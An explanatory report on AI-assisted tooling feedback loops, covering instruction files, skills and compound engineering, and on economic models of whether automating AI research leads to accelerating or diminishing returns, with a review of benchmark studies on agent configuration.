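# AI-assisted tooling feedback loops: acceleration or diminishing returns

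## What a tooling feedback loop is

A tooling feedback loop arises when people use AI agents to improve the instructions, tools and tests those agents use. AI companies run a similar but larger loop, in which their current models help build the next ones. People disagree about whether such loops sustain themselves or bring diminishing returns, and about how much studying the smaller loop helps in understanding the larger one.

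Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a field for phone numbers to a customer database. The agent changes the database on her machine but forgets the migration script, a small program that makes the same change on the live servers. The website goes down at the next release, and she spends an afternoon finding out why. She then has the agent write a one-line rule that every database change needs a migration script, and a test that fails whenever the scripts and the database don't match. The next time she wants a new field, the agent reads the rule, writes the script, runs the test and finishes in ten minutes. Some developers add rules and tests like these after every task, a routine they call compound engineering.

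If she spends the afternoon she saved on more rules and tests, her tools improve again, though the next rule will probably guard against a rarer mistake than the last one. If she works on features for customers instead, she keeps the one new rule but her tools get no better.

The agents in this report consist of a model and a harness. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers. Its maker sets these numbers during training by adjusting them until the network does well on a vast body of examples. Running the finished model to get output is called inference, and an agent does all its daily work through inference. The harness is the software around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory, tests, and the control loop that passes each result back to the model for the next step. With a suitable harness, a model becomes a coding agent, which can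 by itself read files, write code, run it and react to the results, one step at a time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates the arrival of such agents to around 2025. Before that, staff at the company, which makes the Claude models, copied short snippets from a chatbot into their text editors.

Instruction files and skills are two parts of the harness that are especially easy to change. An instruction file is a text file, usually named something like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the agent reads at the start of every session. The developer's rule about migration scripts would go there. A skill is a stored set of instructions and scripts that the agent loads only when a task needs it, such as the steps for publishing a new release.

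Unlike ordinary developers, AI companies also need experiment compute, which is computing power for testing research ideas, separate from the chips that train the final model or run AI workers. Researchers have to test a new training idea before anyone will risk a full training run on it. Companies often use a large part of their chips for these tests, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues.

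### Three loops

In the database story, the developer ran the loop. She noticed the failure, decided it deserved a rule, and judged whether the rule the agent wrote was good.

An agent can also run the loop without a developer. It reviews the records of its own failed tasks, edits its prompts or tools, tries the edited version on a set of test problems, and keeps the edit if the score goes up. "Tooling loop" here covers both arrangements, because both change only the harness and leave the model at the centre unchanged.

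In the research loop, the model itself changes. An AI company's models write code for experiments, run the experiments and help interpret the results. Some experiments reveal a better training method. The company uses it to train its next model, which is, if all goes well, a better researcher than the last.

A fixed model limits what a tooling loop can achieve. A rule can stop an agent from repeating a mistake, and a good search tool can put the right file in front of it, but neither makes the model reason better once it has the file. Today's harnesses could be far below that limit, though how far is an empirical question. The research loop has no such fixed limit, but each iteration is slow and expensive. A developer can add a rule in minutes, while a new model takes a company months and many chips.

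The loops also affect each other. Engineers at AI companies use coding agents too, so a better harness there speeds up the research that leads to the next model. New models, in turn, reach every developer's harness several times a year. A developer who works twice as fast as she did last winter may credit the instruction file she has carefully maintained, but she has also changed models since then. To tell which change was responsible, she would need a comparison that keeps the model the same.

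### Why feedback need not mean acceleration

A tool can improve its own means of improvement without taking off, and an optimizing compiler is one example. Compilers turn source code into programs a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler makes those programs faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, one can run it on itself. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worked through this case in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). An ordinary optimizing compiler gets faster once, and further rounds produce the same output. Yudkowsky then generously assumed that a faster compiler has time to find proportionally more optimizations. If the first round makes it 20% faster than the original, the second brings the total to 24% and the third to 24.8%. The total never exceeds 25%,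 because each round adds only a fifth of what the previous one added.

So gains can fade even when every output is fed back into the process, but they can also hold steady. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. He is slightly richer every year, but his gains don't compound. If he instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests four-fifths of the interest, his holdings grow by 4% a year for as long as he keeps doing so. His yearly gain in dollars keeps rising, which people often call acceleration, but the growth rate stays at 4%.

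Growth accelerates, in the sense used here, only if the growth rate itself rises. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a chip industry whose engineers are programs running on the chips they design, an example he called unrealistic. Suppose chip speeds double with every eighteen months of engineering work. After the first doubling the engineers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that takes four and a half, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Physical limits would stop this well before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity in a finite time, and that it can reach infinity only if the time needed to complete each loop shrinks rapidly towards zero.

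Cunningham and colleagues sort loops by the same three outcomes (fizzling out, exponential growth, self-sustaining acceleration), based on what happens while outside inputs such as human labour and compute stay fixed. In their account, a loop accelerates if the combined strength of its feedback, expressed in elasticities, exceeds one. If it equals exactly one, growth is steady, a case they call a knife-edge. Years of growth at a steady rate are therefore poor evidence that a loop could continue alone, because it is more likely that people keep adding researchers or machines. A loop can also change category, as when a spurt of real acceleration ends because some input runs short.

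The developer's rule about migration scripts seems to behave like the compiler's speed boost. It makes database work faster but does very little to make the next rule easier to find or write. If she instead builds a tool that collects every failed run and drafts a rule for each, later improvements do get easier. Even then, each round of improvement has to make the next one easier by enough to offset the fact that she has already fixed the most common mistakes.

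### The meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

Public arguments about these loops often use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, but people often mean different things by it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has sorted the main uses. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use the phrase for any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark, who wrote Anthropic's account, require full autonomy. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Clark on systems that could "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors on their own".

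The broadest definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) would fit almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, because people have always used tools to make tools. Under the narrowest, nothing counts while human researchers still do a necessary part of the job. When OpenAI reported "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, many observers replied that coding agents are a long way from it, because human engineers still organize, direct and evaluate their work. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports both the claim and the reply, and both can be correct under different definitions. The article also describes the future that Anthropic considers most likely, in which AI-aided software engineering keeps accelerating while humans stay in control of model research. Whether that future counts as RSI also depends on the definition.

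Full automation of research is different from acceleration, and confusing the two is the mistake with the most serious consequences. A company could hand all of its research to AI models and still see progress slow down, if new ideas became harder to find faster than the models became better at finding them. Progress could also speed up while people still do part of the work. Even where AI *could* do research at the same cost as people, regulation or slow adoption may keep humans employed. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the vocabulary back to the 1960s and finds that most of the terms were coined once and never used again. The METR researchers stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and instead refer to self-sustaining acceleration, which one could at least measure.

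### Good, Engelbart and the 2008 debate

The assumption that automation leads to acceleration is as old as the subject. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones again. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first steps are hard to fault, but "unquestionably" is too strong, because each machine could design a better successor while the gains shrink, as they do with the compiler. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report that takes Good's thesis seriously, identifies the key issue as the returns on reinvested thinking, meaning how much further improvement a mind gets from using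 its improved abilities to improve itself.

Three years before Good, the engineer Douglas Engelbart planned a feedback loop that included people. His 1962 report, to which *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* traces all of his later work, proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems, starting with programmers. He chose programmers because they already worked with computers and because one can check a program by seeing whether it works. The best reason was that his own researchers would be programming, so every tool they built for programmers would help them build the next one. He suggested letting a group of four to six people make tools for whatever programming their research required, with little formal measurement at first. If no gains were obvious after about a year, they would take a more scientific approach.

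At a 1968 demonstration in San Francisco, the group showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, which most of the audience had never seen before.

Hanson took up this history forty years later, in a post of 12 November 2008 called "Fund UberTool?". He asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist considering an odd business plan. A company has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements private and use them to make its toolmakers more productive, until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He noted that tools do sometimes improve each other rapidly, but that these bursts usually end quickly, and that no more than three in history had been large and sustained enough to change the growth rate of the world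 economy substantially.

The next day, in "Engelbart as UberTool?", Hanson argued that Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart had a long head start with the most powerful invention of the century and a skilled team devoted to the plan, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The team's tools hadn't made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to outpace the economy when a team like Engelbart's couldn't.

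In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky accepted the history but rejected the comparison. Engelbart's tools helped with the visible part of thinking, such as typing, cutting and pasting, but didn't change the brain that has the ideas. Things would have been different, Yudkowsky wrote in an earlier post, if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. He supposed that Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing goes into fighting the typewriter, in which case an expected gain of 20% becomes 2%. A private group also produces only a small part of the progress it depends on. If it produces 1%, a 50% boost to its own work adds 0.5% overall. These figures are invented, but with any figures, the share of the work a loop touches limits its effect.

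A coding agent falls somewhere between the ordinary mouse and the imaginary one. An instruction file doesn't change the model, just as the mouse didn't change Engelbart's brain, and most of a developer's progress comes from new models that somebody else trained. Yudkowsky's argument applies well up to this point. But an agent, unlike the mouse, can help improve its own tooling. It can propose a rule, write the test and try it out, which is some of the mental labour that Engelbart's tools could not do. Hanson's point about the thousands of small insights also applies to AI companies, although it is weaker if AI models can supply many of those insights.

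Later in the debate, Yudkowsky suggested testing how strong a loop is by changing its output by hand and seeing how the rate of improvement responds. He imagined limiting Intel's engineers to the computers of 1998, or giving them sealed machines from 2018, and asked how long the next doubling of chip performance would take. He said he didn't know, but guessed seventeen or nineteen months instead of eighteen. A reader who had worked at Intel disagreed, estimating that the length of a design cycle would scale closely with computing power. The reader added that making the circuits smaller takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which faster computers would do little to speed up.

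## The condition for a feedback loop to sustain itself

Most mathematical models of the research loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain how new ideas make economies grow. The equation combines two opposing effects, the help each improvement gives to the next and the growing scarcity of easy improvements.

### The standard model of research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the equation for AI research as

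dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, which rises when the same chips can do more or better work, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. The exponents λ and β (lambda and beta) set how strongly effort and past progress affect dA/dt.

λ measures the returns to more effort at one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.41 times as fast, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's experiments or wait for each other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes". In the past, a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up the work, according to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI. That could change if automation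 multiplies the number of researchers faster than anyone learns to organise them.

β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of software, E^λ / A^β. If β is 1 and a team stays the same size, its growth rate halves every time its software gets twice as good. Economists call this "fishing out", and AI researchers have already caught some of the big fish. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples: they removed duplicated text from training data, and they corrected the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Nobody can make either discovery again.

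For any β above zero, then, a team of fixed size improves software by a smaller percentage each year. To keep software quality growing at a steady rate, the team's effort has to grow too. If effort grows by 10% a year, software quality eventually grows by about r times 10% a year, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. As long as effort grows steadily, r also equals the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative effort, the total person-years of work so far, doubles. Doubling cumulative effort makes software 1.41 times as good at r = 0.5 and 2.83 times as good at r = 1.5.

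### When AI does all the research

So far E has come from outside the equation. Suppose AI now does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, chips that ran 1,000 AI researchers can run 2,000. Effort (E) therefore rises in proportion to software quality (A), so E = kA, where k is a constant. Some improvements produce more capable models instead of more copies. To cover these, Chan and colleagues assume that capability gains also increase the effective number of researchers proportionally, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

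Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1−β+λ)

and dividing by A again gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. So on fixed chips and without human help, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has called the outcomes on either side of this line "foom" and "fizzle", as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* recounts, and published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of it. (In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, r stands for the whole exponent 1−β+λ. The dividing line is 1 there too, but the values are not comparable.)

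A numerical example shows why the threshold is 1, meaning one doubling of output per doubling of input. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a system in which 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, of which 2 are reinvested as input, so input grows by 1%. At 400 units of input, 1% growth takes 4 units, so if the system reinvests the same share of output, output must have doubled to 40 to maintain that rate. If output has reached 50 instead, the system reinvests 5 units and input grows by 1.25%.

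Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table shows how many years each doubling takes when β is 1 and the first takes one year.

| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 | no limit |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 3.4 |

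At r = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, but software keeps improving and is 32 times as good after eleven years. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 years, much as with Yudkowsky's chip engineers.

How fast progress accelerates depends on the values of λ and β as well as their ratio, r. With β at 1, an r of 1.5 requires a λ of 1.5, meaning that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. That is hard to reconcile with the stepping-on-toes effect, and economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take 6.3 years.

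Hardly anyone expects software to become infinitely good after 3.4 or 6.3 years. In the table's bottom row, the fortieth doubling would take about 43 seconds. A round of improvement involves running experiments and usually training a new model, and it is hard to see how both could fit into that time. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, if rounds had a minimum length but each still improved software by the same percentage, growth would settle into a very fast but steady exponential. Growth would later flatten as software approached the best that the hardware allows.

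That ceiling may be a long way up. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that software has room for roughly a trillionfold improvement, or forty doublings. The estimate starts from the human brain, which learns over a lifetime using perhaps a hundred-thousandth of the calculations that Forethought expected a coming model to need for training. If the two kinds of calculation are equally useful, a 100,000-fold gain must be possible. Better data and algorithms than the brain's might multiply that gain by a further ten thousand to ten billion. These figures are guesswork, and Forethought presents them in a rough research note. But wherever the ceiling is, r has to drop below 1 before software reaches it.

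World population has already gone through such a change. According to Davidson and colleagues, it took 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, bringing it to 6.4 billion in 2000. More people could farm more land, and they thought of better ways to farm it. The next doubling will take longer than 40 years, if it happens at all, because birth rates have fallen.

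The simple model can mislead even far below any ceiling, because E includes only thinking. Epoch AI points out that software research also depends on experiments. If those experiments need a lot of computing power, and better software does little to reduce that need, an r above 1 makes acceleration look easier than it is.

### When AI does part of the research

At AI companies today, people still do part of the research, so effort doesn't rise in proportion to software quality. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that covers this case. They ask how much faster new improvements arrive when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, where higher efficiency means reaching a given level of capability with less training compute. Past ideas affect the search for new ones directly, since they may open up new questions or leave fewer to answer. Higher efficiency also makes models more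 capable, and more capable models help find new ideas.

They express each of these effects as an elasticity, which is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Where one effect leads to another, the elasticities multiply. Progress accelerates if

(direct effect of efficiency on new ideas) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new ideas) > 1

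Suppose 1% more efficiency directly speeds up the flow of new ideas by 0.5%. Suppose it also makes models 1% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up the flow by 0.3%. The total is 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.8, and growth gradually slows. If the company reorganises its research so that models can take over more of it, and the 0.3 rises to 0.6, the total becomes 1.1 and growth accelerates. Because the elasticities in the indirect effect multiply, a low value for any one of them reduces the whole effect. For example, a model that writes excellent experiment code adds little if the experiments then wait weeks for available chips.

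The condition for full automation is a special case of this one. In Jones's equation, the direct effect is 1−β, and when AI does all the research, the chain through capability has strength λ. The sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. If a 1% gain in software raises research effort by only 0.5%, because people supply the rest, the chain is half as strong, and r has to exceed 2 instead of 1. Without AI's help, only the direct effect remains. It has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there has taken ever more researchers.

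Feedback can also run through revenue. Better models earn more money, which buys more chips, which train better models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that these economic loops add to the technological ones, and that growth becomes explosive if their combined strength overcomes diminishing returns. Progress could still accelerate if it relied on buying more chips, but the acceleration would not be self-sustaining in the sense used here.

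Cunningham and colleagues' condition depends only on abilities that help with AI research. Models' ability to optimise algorithms could therefore improve at an increasing rate while their ability to do other work in the economy did not. This might happen if training data for other work ran short.

Measuring capability with a single number, as the simple model does, also implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into many tasks, only some of which AI can do at all. For progress to accelerate, both the share of tasks that AI can do and the amount of work each chip does on those tasks must grow fast enough, because extra growth in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

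Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and an AI that can do 90% of the tasks. If no task can substitute for another, the people do best to concentrate on the remaining 10%. That multiplies the company's research by at most ten, however efficient the AI becomes. Suppose instead that the AI learns to do more and more tasks but gets no more efficient, and that the company's chips do as much work as another 1,000 researchers. The company then never has the equivalent of more than 2,000 researchers, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

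In Tadepalli's model, automation is never complete, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if the share of work left to people shrinks fast enough. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if automation keeps advancing quickly. So how fast AI takes over research tasks matters, as well as how many it has already taken over.

### Growth spurts and low ceilings

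Spurts of acceleration can end because any of these elasticities can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI will probably be much better at some parts of model training than at others.

Suppose that training a model requires generating practice answers and then updating the model on them, and that each process uses half of the compute. The costs add up, so overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of updating (A1) and of generating (A2) as follows:

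1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

The terms for generating and updating both start at 1, so A starts at 0.5. If AI makes generating ten times as efficient and updating doesn't change, A rises to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, which is 1.8 times its starting value. If generating became infinitely efficient, A would rise only to 1, which is twice its starting value and 10% higher than after the tenfold gain.

This weakens the feedback loop as well as the gains. At the start, making generation 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold gain, generation uses only an eleventh of the compute, so another 1% raises overall efficiency by 0.09%. This elasticity is one link in the loop from better algorithms to better models to new ideas, so the loop becomes more than four-fifths weaker, even if models help researchers as much as ever.

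Computer engineers know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 used it to argue that extra processors can do only so much for a program. If a fraction p of the running time benefits from an improvement, and that part becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With p at 0.5 and s at 10, this gives 1.8 again, and however large s gets, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − p). A developer who spends 30% of her week writing code could finish her usual work at most 1.43 times as fast if the writing took no time at all. Forward Future's *The bottleneck migrates* describes how Anthropic ran into this limit. Once Claude was writing a flood of code, the holdup moved to the people who had to review it, and the company itself cited Amdahl's law.

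Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with faster machines tend to take on bigger problems. A developer whose agent writes tests at almost no cost may want ten times as many tests. Her gain then depends on how much the extra tests are worth to her.

A stalled loop can also restart. When updating uses ten-elevenths of the compute, researchers have a strong reason to work on it, and if AI can help with that too, overall progress speeds up. Whether it can help may depend on how many resources it takes to check a result. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where checking takes few resources, as when researchers try to make a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with new architectures, the basic designs of networks, where checking takes more.

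Some processes have little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues mention kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. If kernels are 50% efficient, perfect ones would be only twice as fast, and if they account for half of the total running time, the total speeds up by only a third. An agent that speeds up these kernels by 20%, then 30%, has less than another 30% left to gain, even though its progress may look like the start of something explosive. Other parts of AI software have had far more room to improve. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

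Both limits matter for tooling loops because the model in the loop stays the same. Suppose that 40% of a coding agent's failures happen because it lacks information, such as the rule about migration scripts, and 60% happen because it reasons badly about information it has. A perfect instruction file would remove only the 40%. The developer might fix most of those failures in a few weeks and then find that new rules hardly help. A new model could restart her loop. If it makes half as many reasoning mistakes but still doesn't know her project, missing information would cause 57% of its failures without the file, so her work on the file becomes more valuable.

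*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts changes to an agent's harness among the fastest feedback loops, since a round can take seconds. But it predicts that a fixed agent that keeps redesigning its own harness would probably soon run out of improvements, because the harness is a small part of what makes AI good at research. This is a judgement about how much harnesses contribute, which experiments can settle but the mathematics can't.

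Such experiments usually report the percentage of test tasks an agent completes, which can't exceed 100%, so an agent at 98% can gain only two more points. But going from 98% to 99% halves its failures, so it works twice as long between them, and time between failures has no upper limit. The same paper notes that this time becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%, and that an agent could get there on a narrow set of tasks without being especially intelligent. A developer whose agent's pass rate levels off at 98% therefore can't tell from the curve alone whether her tooling loop has weakened. She also has to know whether the remaining failures are still getting rarer and how serious each one is.

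## How developers build up agent tooling, and where the gains level off

### Compound engineering

Every, a company that publishes a newsletter and makes software, turned the developer's tooling loop into a fixed routine while building Cora, an AI email assistant. Its *Compound Engineering* describes four steps. First, the developer and the agent plan a feature, partly by studying how similar features work. Next, the agent writes the code. Several agents then review it, each looking for one kind of problem, such as security holes or slow database queries, and a person decides whether to accept the result. In the fourth step, which Every calls compounding, the agent records lessons from the task for use in later plans.

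Where a lesson goes depends on how often agents will need it. A preference that applies to all work goes into CLAUDE.md. The solution to a particular problem goes into a searchable folder of notes, which agents check when they plan something similar. A designer's usual colours and spacing might become a skill. If the same kind of mistake keeps appearing in review, the developer can build a test for it, or a new review agent (Every's plugin contains fourteen). Many developers use only the simplest of these methods. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study of public code repositories in which instruction files such as CLAUDE.md were often the only method, and fewer than 20% of repositories used skills or specialised agents.

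Every's *My AI Had Already Fixed the Code Before I Saw It* (2025) describes one example of this cycle. A developer who wanted Cora to notice when users get annoyed gave Claude a sample conversation, in which a user asks the same question more and more curtly, and had it write a test for whether Cora catches the annoyance. Claude then wrote a prompt for detecting frustration and revised it until the test passed. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the developer had Claude run the test ten times, and Cora caught the frustration in only four. Claude read the records of the six failures and found that the prompt missed polite complaints, such as "Hmm, not quite" after a repeated request. Once the prompt covered these, Cora passed nine times out of ten. The procedure then went into CLAUDE.md, so the agent can start from it the next time Every needs to detect an emotion.

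The rise from four to nine shows that the detector improved, at least on the conversation Claude had tuned it for. For the gains to compound, the entry in CLAUDE.md must also make the next detector faster to build, and Every supports that claim with its own experience. It also reports that an hour spent building a review agent saves ten hours of review over the next year, and it recommends spending half of engineering time on improving the system instead of on features. Every promotes the method, its evidence has no comparison group, and the models improved over the same period. Even if the ten-hour figure is right, gains compound only if later hours of tool-building save as much as the first.

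Will Larson tried the routine at the company Imprint and gives an outsider's view in *Learning from Every's Compound Engineering*. Setting it up took about an hour. Larson considered planning and coding with agents well known, and review by agents fairly well known. He found the compounding step more useful, because Imprint's engineers had been updating their instruction files by hand, and only when somebody noticed a problem and thought to do it. Larson called the routine extremely effective at making good habits automatic, but gave no measured gain. He guessed that the makers of Claude Code and Cursor, two popular coding tools, would build many of these practices into their products within months, giving much of the same benefit to developers who had never heard of compound engineering.

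### Tests of instruction files and skills

Researchers have tested parts of this routine by giving agents the same tasks with and without them. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took 138 tasks from twelve Python projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Four coding agents attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated. The researchers also tested generated files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from well-known open-source projects. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed a set of tests.

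Instruction files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average. Generated files lowered it by 2% on the new tasks and by 0.5% on SWE-bench. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) overstates the results when it claims that instruction files tend to reduce success. The effect on cost was much clearer. Generated files raised the cost per task by 20% to 23%, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

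The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which explains the extra cost. Most of the developers' files included an overview of the code, but it didn't help agents reach the relevant parts any sooner, presumably because they could find their way around without it.

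Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with newer models, in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without an instruction file and 56% with one. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 59% without one and 57% with one. The sample was so small that the experiment would have missed a 30-point effect about two times in five. The near-misses are more informative. In one, the agent had to write code that renewed a login before it expired, but its code instead retried after a failure. This was a design error, which a file of facts about the project was unlikely to prevent.

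The instruction file in one of Khatri's projects has a warning that the full test suite takes more than twenty minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full suite less often and finished about a quarter sooner. This was an exploratory finding on five tasks, but pass rates don't measure this kind of benefit. They also don't measure whether code follows most conventions. A rule that every module must record errors in the same way may save a developer a lot of reviewing time, but code that breaks the rule can still pass every test.

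Skills have done better. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 specialist tasks, with and without skills that people had chosen for them. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Natural science tasks gained the most, at 28.8 points, while software engineering tasks gained 11.6. The most useful skills contained things an agent couldn't easily work out, such as the quirks of a data source or the exact format required for a result, whereas an overview of a project's code mostly repeats what the agent can read for itself.

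The 16.6-point average probably overstates what a developer would gain, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and their agents already had the right skills available. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark designed to address this limitation, points out that in real use an agent has to choose from whatever skills someone has installed, often while keeping notes from earlier work.

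Agents were much worse at writing skills than at using them. On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues had the agent write its own skills before attempting each task, and it scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, or writing them took effort away from the task. Some of the skills stated errors as fact.

This result counts against tooling loops that run without people, but less against compound engineering. The agents in SkillsBench wrote their advice before trying the task, whereas Every's agents write theirs afterwards, when they know what went wrong. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports better results for rules that a program evolved. With GPT-5 mini, a small model, the evolved rules led to a pass rate of 46% on one benchmark, compared with 31% for rules written by people. On 100 tasks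 in larger projects, the evolved rules made the code shorter but not noticeably more correct.

Checks that a program enforces seem more reliable than written rules. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites an experiment in which turning written instructions into executable checks raised compliance from 67% to 88%. The paper also reports replays of some past failures from a personal repository of documents and scripts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left outdated numbers in the documentation in all three runs without an automatic check, but in neither of the two runs it completed with one. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, exaggerated time estimates in two out of three runs both with and without a written rule against it. These samples are tiny, but the results agree with the larger experiment. In the database story, the test for missing migration scripts is probably more useful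 than the rule.

### Why the gains level off

A rule against a rare mistake takes about as long to write as a rule against a common one. Suppose an agent makes a hundred kinds of mistake, with the second most common occurring half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Rules that stop the ten most common kinds would prevent 56% of all mistakes, and rules against the next ten only another 13%. These proportions are invented, but any developer who starts with the mistakes that bother her most will see her gains shrink in the same way. The remaining mistakes are also harder to fix with a rule, as Khatri's near-misses suggest.

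Additional rules can also interfere with each other. In SkillsBench, tasks that came with one skill gained 18.0 points, tasks with two or three gained 19.0, and tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Compact skills raised pass rates by 19.0 points, but exhaustive ones by only 0.7. However, tasks that need four or more skills may simply be harder, and the evidence on instruction files suggests that length matters little. Practitioners often recommend keeping CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines, but *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* reports that no controlled comparison had tested that advice. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions in which a file's length had no significant effect on how well agents followed it. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of length on success either. A long file costs more to process, but it may impair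 an agent's work less than people fear.

Developers rarely prune the instruction files they write for coding agents. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number in a file more than triples over its lifetime. The longer an instruction has been there, the less likely anyone is to delete it. Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added it. If two instructions prevent the same mistake, deleting either one looks harmless, but deleting both brings the mistake back. A complete test would have to try every combination of instructions, about 550 billion for the median file of 39. So people leave old instructions in place until they lose patience and rewrite most of the file, after which it grows faster than before.

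As a remedy, Chakrabarti proposes writing the reason next to each rule, in a comment that only the file's maintainers see. In a simulation, AI models maintained instructions over 51 rounds. The instructions ended up 211% longer than necessary without comments, but only 1.4% longer with them. Agents met the same share of the requirements either way.

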